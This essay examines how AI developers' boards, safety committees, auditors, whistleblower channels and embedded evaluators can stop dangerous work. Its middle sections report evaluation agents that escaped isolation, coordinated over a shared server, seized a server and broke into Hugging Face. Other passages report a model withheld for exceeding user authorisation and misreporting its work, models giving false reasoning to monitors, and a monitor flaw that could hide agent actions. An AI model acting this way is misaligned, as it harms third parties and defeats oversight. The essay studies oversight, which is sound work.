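Two disasters can't show whether a powerful risk officer usually helps, because nobody writes a report about a bank that avoided a loss. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli looked for a general pattern across about 70 large listed American banking groups from 1995 to 2010. They scored the strength of each group's risk function every year, based on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best-paid people there, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

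Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Using the previous year's score helps address the possibility that a bank strengthened its risk function because it had just lost money. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, so that permanent differences between banks would not produce the result. But a cautious new chief executive might promote the risk officer and also make safer loans, which could make the officer appear responsible for the effects of the chief executive's caution. The score is also a poor measure of refusals, since a well-paid risk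 officer may never have stopped anything.

By contrast, *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, followed 157 large American banks over much the same years and found that those that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new and risky derivatives. The paper suggests that trading managers policed themselves less once someone else had the job of watching for risk. The two results are compatible if creating the post does little good, or some harm, unless the person in it has real standing. That reading is plausible, but it remains a guess because neither study randomly assigned risk officers to banks.

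### What OpenAI's board learned in 2022 and 2023

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review such releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

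The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test from an employee, who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. The directors controlled the whole company, but they could not object to the test until they knew about it.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom held valuable shares, threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. As Stokel-Walker recounts, investors also pressed for Altman's return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

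The episode shows that a legal power can have little effect if the people who must live with the decision refuse to accept it. The directors had given the staff almost no evidence for their accusation, which made it easy to side with Altman. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode does not prove that a board would fail if it tried to stop a dangerous model.

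Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to control a launch. A board that can order a two-week delay can respond to a worrying test result without provoking a crisis, and employees are much less likely to resign over the delay than over a dismissal.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has this smaller kind of power. OpenAI formed it in 2024 with Altman among its members. He left that September, when the committee became an independent part of the board, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

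A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit that controls it is now called the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general agreed not to object, on conditions set out in an October 2025 memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the memorandum contain most of the committee's protection.

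When the company's directors deal with safety and security, paragraph 8 allows them to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This duty is unusually strong, but outsiders can hardly check a director's motives. A director could also sincerely believe that OpenAI needs more revenue to fulfil its mission, and so consider revenue in safety and security decisions.

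The scope of the duty depends on what counts as a safety issue. Not For Private Gain's *November update* (2025) interprets the paragraph as covering every action and decision of the committee's members. If that is right, the committee can extend the duty to a new subject by taking up that subject. OpenAI has not published its own interpretation.

Paragraph 9 makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit and provides for a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. With an approval right, the company could not release a model until the committee agreed. But the right should be "consistent with current practice", which OpenAI described in its 2024 update: the company's leaders brief the committee on major releases, and the committee can delay one. That may be only a right to object. The contract would probably show which right the committee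 has, but OpenAI has not published it. The attorney general was to receive a copy.

The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but under paragraph 10 may attend all meetings of its board and receives whatever safety information the board receives. That access would not have helped with the India test, because nobody had told the board. The chair also needs the right to approach the safety teams directly and to see test results that managers have not chosen to present. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have "regular engagement" with those teams, which is useful if the committee's members decide whom to meet.

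Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee therefore does not have to prove that the company broke a rule. The foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but does not need permission to make one. Paragraph 11 does not mention halting training or internal tests. The committee may be able to stop those too, because its general oversight covers "model development and deployment", but it would lose time if it had to argue about its powers during an emergency.

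### How the committee has used its power

For some time the public could not tell whether the committee had ever used this authority. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that in November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he had to testify in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and had often caused delays by asking for more data. He also said it had met no pushback.

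This is the best evidence that the committee does something. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee had delayed, for how long, and what changed as a result. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for things they were willing to give. A refusal that costs the company a lot of money would be a better test. It is also hard to see why confidentiality prevented Kolter from giving a bare count in November, since the same count seems to have done no harm in May.

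The committee has little formal independence. Of the four members named in 2024, all but Kolter also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain points out that D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign website, he also owned shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a 20-billion-dollar contract about two months after the memorandum. Sitting on both the committee and the board has the advantage that members hear the company's plans early. But they also approve those plans, and may be reluctant to block a launch they have already supported.

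Not For Private Gain found that all the committee members it examined are part-time, and it found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for the committee. Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, the company must lend the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So the committee may have a way to get staff that it has not used. The committee is also supposed to be able to overrule the company on safety. Yet when Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case, he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part that "ensures safety".

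The memorandum does not protect the committee's members from removal. The foundation's board could replace a troublesome member, and nine of its 11 directors are also directors of the company. A fixed term would help, as would a duty to tell the attorney general about any removal and the reasons for it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little a release committee can do about decisions made at lower levels of the company. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, and the attack followed within the week. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

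A handful of part-time directors cannot approve every evaluation. OpenAI could instead let any engineer on the incident team stop a test, and require approval from an independent safety officer to restart it. A mistaken stop would usually waste only some computing time, so it makes sense for stopping to be much easier than restarting. The committee would set the conditions for a restart and review the restarts the officer approved.

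### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He can observe meetings of the company's board but has no vote on it. His appointment met a condition in paragraph 14 of the memorandum that, by late October, a second director besides Kolter should serve only on the nonprofit's board.

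In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

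*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and suggests it may have been a publicity move, because it came during the uproar over Hugging Face. The timing is suspicious, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have found someone less likely to embarrass it. Christiano adds technical knowledge to a committee that had relied mostly on Kolter for it, and he has publicly taken a position that would make it awkward for him to stay silent later.

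Christiano is still only one member of the committee. If the other four have stayed, three of them also sit on the company's board and could outvote him and Kolter together. He probably also has limited time, since the OpenAI Foundation's announcement mentions another post, as a senior technical adviser. His own standard seems the right one for judging his appointment, but almost none of the committee's behaviour can be verified from outside.

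OpenAI's first annual report on its mission could change that. Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish one at least once a year, and the restructuring closed in late October 2025. Not For Private Gain found no report in September 2026, and none appears to have come out by mid-November. The group had asked OpenAI to include the wording of the committee's approval right, the number of staff who support the committee, and each time the committee had delayed a model. Competitors would learn little from any of these.

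### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a finished model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explaining that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised, or for telling them accurately what work it had done.

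Jain described a trade-off between these qualities and "laziness". A model that gives up at the first obstacle is safe but not very useful, while one that always persists may get around an obstacle that somebody put there on purpose. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, which is something customers want, but OpenAI held it back because of how it behaved as it persisted. The refusal therefore had a commercial cost.

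OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed who decided to hold the model back, which is the most important missing fact for a director or regulator trying to judge whether anyone there has the authority to stop a release. The SSC may have halted the release, advised against it, or heard about the decision afterwards. If managers made the decision themselves, they were careful on this occasion, but we can't tell from this case whether anyone could have stopped them from going ahead.

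The public also didn't learn how often the model took unauthorised actions, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or whether employees could keep using the model. Such a model could do a lot of damage inside the company that built it. OpenAI could have answered these questions in a one-page decision record without describing how to make the model misbehave.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

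Anthropic has put its main check outside the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it appoints and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Stokel-Walker's account of the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders can therefore outvote new shareholders on these matters but cannot use their shares to choose a majority of the board.

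The trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee in one important way, because they do not also run the business they oversee. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, still called choosing five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier thought this might preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and it could easily do both.

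However, the trust's power is over directors, and Anthropic can release a model much faster than the trust can change directors. Suppose the trustees heard on a Tuesday that Anthropic would launch a dangerous model on Friday. They would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them, and those directors would then have to instruct the company's managers. The trust would have trouble stopping a particular launch this way, though it could correct a company that had been careless for a year.

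Anthropic's board could stop the release of a powerful model, since under Delaware law a company's directors have ultimate authority over its business. But as Frazier noted, the prospectus does not seem to require managers to ask the board before such a release. Without such a requirement, the board can intervene only if it knows about the release and cares enough to act, which is a weaker default than requiring managers to ask first. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, outsiders learned that somebody there had been willing to refuse, but not whether the trust or the board was involved.

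Anthropic could fix much of this with a short rule that no model above a stated level of risk can be used, inside or outside the company, until a committee of the trust's directors approves it in writing. Anthropic has more independent people at the top than OpenAI, but no explicit rule requires it to bring a release to them. OpenAI has an explicit power over releases, but most of the people who hold it also direct the company. It could give that power to more independent people, and neither company needs to wait for a law to make these changes.

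### What internal auditors would add

Part-time overseers at either company would still depend on managers for most of what they know. Internal auditors, who are usually employees, could reduce that dependence by checking whether the company's controls work and reporting directly to its board. Listed companies and banks normally have internal auditors, but most AI developers' safety frameworks do not mention them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how to set up such a team.

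Audits can cover models, the systems around models, or governance. An audit of a model might check whether a dangerous-capability test measures what it is supposed to measure. An audit of systems would check whether the monitors are running and whether anyone responds to their alerts. Such an audit could have exposed the unmonitored evaluations at OpenAI. Auditors of governance would trace a few releases from the first test to the final decision to see whether the right people had the right evidence in time.

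Governance audits are the cheapest of these and stay accurate the longest, because companies change their committees less often than their models. But they can give false comfort unless someone also examines the technology. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented its risks and written incident procedures but failed to repair a known flaw that hackers used to get into its systems in 2017.

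Organisation charts and policies show auditors only what the company intends. To learn what happens in practice, auditors need interviews and incident records, and for some questions, logs or access to the model itself. That access creates a security risk, particularly if it includes the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitored sessions, time limits and secure rooms, and want auditors to state plainly when restricted access has weakened their conclusions.

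One proposal is for a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. Employees know the systems and can handle secrets more safely, but outsiders may doubt that they can audit their own company impartially. Hiring an outside firm for everything looks more independent, but the firm may also want to sell the company other services. Safety engineers who move into the audit team should not audit controls they recently helped to build.

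Speed is a harder problem. Companies typically audit their riskiest activities once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a company could release three models between audits. Quarterly audits would take a lot of time from the safety staff whose work the auditors want to protect. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual reviews of governance, automated checks of systems, and quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after an incident or a sudden gain in capability. Even a quick review would take too long to inform a launch decision due within a week.

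Internal auditors also cannot refuse anything. They tell the board whether a control works, and the board has to act. At OpenAI they would ordinarily report to the company's own Audit and Risk Committee, which the memorandum requires. They should also report safety matters directly to the SSC, without first clearing their findings with the managers whose releases the SSC may have to stop. The chief audit executive needs protection from those managers too, so the committee should have to approve any decision to dismiss that person or cut the audit budget.

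## Getting staff warnings to someone who can act

A committee that can stop a release needs to hear when something is wrong, and the people who notice first are usually engineers several levels below it. Someone has to understand what the event means and pass the warning to a person with the authority to stop the work. That person should then answer in writing. If the answer is bad or never comes, the employee needs somewhere outside the company to take the warning.

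A warning can fail at any of these steps even if the others work. An engineer may see odd network traffic and mistake it for a bug, or may understand it but tell a manager who has no power over the experiment. Word of the Challenger waivers never reached the officials who approved the launch.

A staff warning should go in the decision record, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to name whoever overrode it. They also want staff who object to be protected from punishment, as Toyota's factory workers are when they pull the "andon cord" to stop the production line. The company should also have a deadline for answering the warning in writing. If the deadline passes, the warning should go automatically to the next manager up, so that the employee doesn't have to confront their own boss to escalate it.

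### The Hugging Face incident as a chain of decisions

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The AI agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to use a shared server as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which roughly 700 joined the attack. No person directed the agents, but OpenAI's staff had been making decisions about such agents for two months. OpenAI's technical report dates many of these decisions.

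The first message appeared on 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked others for a missing file. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not published which team this was, whom it told, or whether the people running the training heard about it. The people running the training could have halted it, which might have mattered a great deal because the model that later led the attack was in training while the message board and the internet connection were available. OpenAI later found that improper data sharing by agents became much more frequent as one of that model's training runs went on.

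On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that the test didn't need to stop. Their advice is more understandable than it looks in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. But the agents weren't supposed to be communicating with each other. The on-call staff could have recommended a stop, and whoever ran the test could presumably have ordered one. OpenAI has not disclosed who received the advice, whether anyone disagreed, or what would have justified stopping.

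After the server crashed on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and reported a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier.

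That is the clearest communication failure, because the people who could have kept the tests off didn't know something their own staff had established. They seem to have treated the episode as an ordinary software flaw, which it partly was. A patch fixes the flaw but doesn't stop agents from looking for ways around whatever blocks them. Outsiders don't know who approved the restart or what that person had read.

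Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and had a new message board the same day. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing over the next five days, so an automatic control or a monitor would have had to stop them. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if they had covered these tests, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

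Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After another internal alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and that OpenAI's server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It made the connection with Hugging Face's help, a week after the attack had ended, though it might eventually have traced the attack by itself.

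Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Not For Private Gain quotes an employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that at least some staff had recognised a pattern.

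METR's investigation can't show who should have acted. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved, mostly from 7 July onwards. Their remit excluded the May training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation process. The public account of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

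OpenAI plans to list the kinds of model behaviour that staff must report to more senior people, with a set response for each level of severity. It also plans to specify who can pause an activity and who approves restarting it. The list would include unauthorised coordination between agents in separate runs, so the responders would have had to report their discovery on 27 June even if they thought it was minor. This seems like the right fix, but OpenAI was still developing the list in August.

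### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Whether employees pass on a warning also depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation.

On 1 October OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three employees "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October. In it, OpenAI said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described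 in public, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith.

The researchers give a different account. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

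The three fired researchers also wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other oversight bodies. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from disagreeing openly.

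In OpenAI's favor, the company evidently tolerated public criticism from Balesni and Korbak for a while, so it is less likely that their public posts alone cost them their jobs. On 10 September Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. But OpenAI's tolerance of these posts is little evidence either way about Korbak's explanation, which concerns warnings he gave inside the company.

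OpenAI's statements don't specify what information the researchers mishandled, when they did so, or which rule they broke. A company can have good reasons to keep employment matters private, but OpenAI could still show the file to an independent lawyer, or to the committee the researchers wrote to, and publish whether that reader agreed with the dismissals. Even without knowing who is right, OpenAI's remaining staff may become more careful, because those unsure what they may tell METR are safest telling it very little.

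Money can also keep people quiet without anyone threatening them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly two million dollars in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could end humanity, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before he would have received his shares. Few employees can afford to do this, and some who share Coxon's worries probably stay quiet until they receive their shares.

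### Channels outside the company

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws did not help them, because the risks they feared did not yet involve breaking the law. Newer measures partly fix this.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Office reporting tool | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
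|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Open since November 2025 | A bill, still pending in early November 2026 |
| **Who can use it** | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a professional connection to an AI provider | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a specific danger |
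| **Who receives it** | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power over the issue | The AI Office, anonymously if the sender wishes | Federal officials, Congress, or supervisors |
| **Main omissions** | Most other staff; smaller dangers that break no rule; the press | Dangers that do not breach the AI Act | Financial rewards; the press |

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects. In the Hugging Face incident, suppose a network engineer at OpenAI had noticed the message board in May and written to the attorney general. The engineer would probably have had no protection under these provisions, because assessing catastrophic risks was probably not part of the job. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill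 or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident, and few people would have inferred that from some strange files on a server.

The federal bill would suit this engineer better. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill covers an AI company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the current proposals before passing them.

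The European tool is more useful than a simple drop box because it lets the AI Office ask an anonymous sender questions and report back on progress. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. But the directive works through the laws of EU countries, which may offer little help to an engineer who loses a job in San Francisco.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. The company must give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on the investigation, and must inform its officers and directors every quarter. This schedule is useful for a problem that builds up slowly, such as a neglected safeguard. But the first break-in at Hugging Face came only two weeks after the June alarm at OpenAI, so a monthly update could have arrived after the attack.

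Under SB 53, a covered employee who sues over a dismissal has to show only that their warning contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Korbak's warnings to his managers might qualify for this protection if he reasonably believed the danger was grave enough. His conversations with METR probably would not, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. If he sued under SB 53, his case would depend heavily on whether the warnings or the conversations led to his dismissal.

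### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best evidence on whether such protections are worth having comes from research on fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had exposed them. Among the people and institutions identified, employees accounted for 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for only 7%.

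Among cases where an employee came forward and their name was known, 82% ended with the person being fired, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed. Dyck and colleagues wondered why anyone would come forward despite this, and looked at whether money made a difference.

Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies sell a lot to the government, so their employees can often claim a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries.

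Rewards are a plausible explanation for this large difference, but healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too. For example, ordinary staff may recognise false bills more easily than false accounts. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show what share of all frauds employees expose. Still, it suggests that a regulator who relies only on auditors will miss much of what employees know.

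Rewards would be harder to arrange for AI, because a dangerous test that harmed nobody doesn't produce money to share, as a fraud usually does. SB 53 offers no reward, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even a 30% share of that would be $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo had at stake. A reward large enough to matter would have to come from somewhere else, such as a fund that all developers pay into.

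### Staff concern about unreleased models

Employees without a suitable official channel can talk to reporters, and many seem to be doing so. On 24 November 2026 Axios published an account of internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. According to Infobae's summary, *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026), many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models. A third option under discussion is to restrict future models to internal use.

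The sources said that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating in training to earn rewards, even when that means getting past safety barriers. They said the models also show less of their reasoning, and sometimes give false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared the executives would put profit before safety.

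An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company can slow down or hold a model back even when that hurts its own interests. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. In the replies Infobae reports, neither company denied that the unreleased models behave this way.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this. More than two dozen people is a lot for a news story but a small share of the two companies' staff, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Readers can't tell how many of the sources worked on the models and how many had only heard about them. But staff have expressed a milder version of these concerns under their own names. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for regulating the pace of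 development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown, so it doesn't confirm the most alarming claims in the Axios report.

The story quickly got politicians' attention. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes Representative Greg Casar as saying that Americans deserved to hear directly from these employees. But a congressman who reads an anonymous quotation can't ask the employee behind it for the test results. If that employee went to a regulator through a protected channel, the regulator could ask follow-up questions and demand the documents from the company.

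### Leaks, secrets and mistaken alarms

The reasons for withholding trade secrets and security details from the public apply to leaks too. In early July, for example, some OpenAI employees knew about a serious flaw in software that other companies also use, and publishing the details as a warning could have endangered those companies. Leaks can also do harm inside a company. Managers who expect their memos to appear in the press will write fewer and show them to fewer colleagues, so fewer people can notice that something is wrong.

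Protected channels deal with much of this by limiting who receives the information. An attorney general can read a trade secret without publishing it. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Americans can already disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law, but the Act again leaves out dangers that are still legal. A developer could cover those dangers itself by naming a few outside recipients to whom any employee may disclose anything relevant to safety, while enforcing ordinary confidentiality with everyone else. If OpenAI had published such a list with METR on it, the dispute over the three researchers would be much narrower.

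A company that encourages warnings will receive more that turn out to be wrong, since a junior engineer often sees only part of a system. Halting a training run for every mistaken warning would be very expensive, and managers would start to ignore warnings. The first response can be as small as pausing one test for an hour.

SB 53 and the federal bill protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong. This seems right, since an employee usually can't investigate fully before speaking up. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that rewarding whistleblowers led to more frivolous lawsuits. But a court can usually establish whether a fraud took place, whereas a warning about a future catastrophe may never be proved right or wrong. Judges will find it hard to decide which of those warnings were reasonable.

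An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a safety warning first to make the dismissal look like retaliation. SB 53 makes this a real risk for companies because it holds them to a high standard of proof. A company can protect itself by recording problems with an employee's work as they arise and giving its reasons for a dismissal in writing, since the standard is much harder to meet if those reasons were only given verbally.

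## Letting outsiders check

An employee's warning reaches outsiders only if someone inside the company is worried enough to send it. A regular outside check doesn't require a worried employee, but its value depends on who selects and pays the checker, what the checker may see, whom they may question, what they may publish, and what happens if they object.

A company can spoil an outside check by restricting what checkers see, controlling what they publish, or leaving no one able to act on their objections. Any one of these is enough. If the company controls their report, checkers can't inform the public even when they have full access. They will also have little to publish if they have seen only one training run, however free they are to publish it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most AI developers an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

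Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model through an external interface before its release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests reveal little about how a model behaves inside the developer's own systems, or whether anyone there responds to alarms. It favours placing evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

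In an early trial of this access, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

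### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside them.

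The table applies the questions to each arrangement. Its main sources are Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that Zvi quotes from OpenAI and Apollo.

| | Faculty at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
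|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects the checker?** | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | OpenAI |
| **Who pays?** | Anthropic | Unclear | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Unclear |
| **What may they see?** | Access "comparable to an employee's", with details unsettled | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
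| **Whom may they question?** | Employees | Approved staff; others once OpenAI knows | Unclear | Approved researchers | Unclear |
| **What may they publish?** | Unsettled in September | Two reports, after redactions | Findings, after redactions | One report, after redactions, with no results on internal-only models | Findings, as the work progresses |
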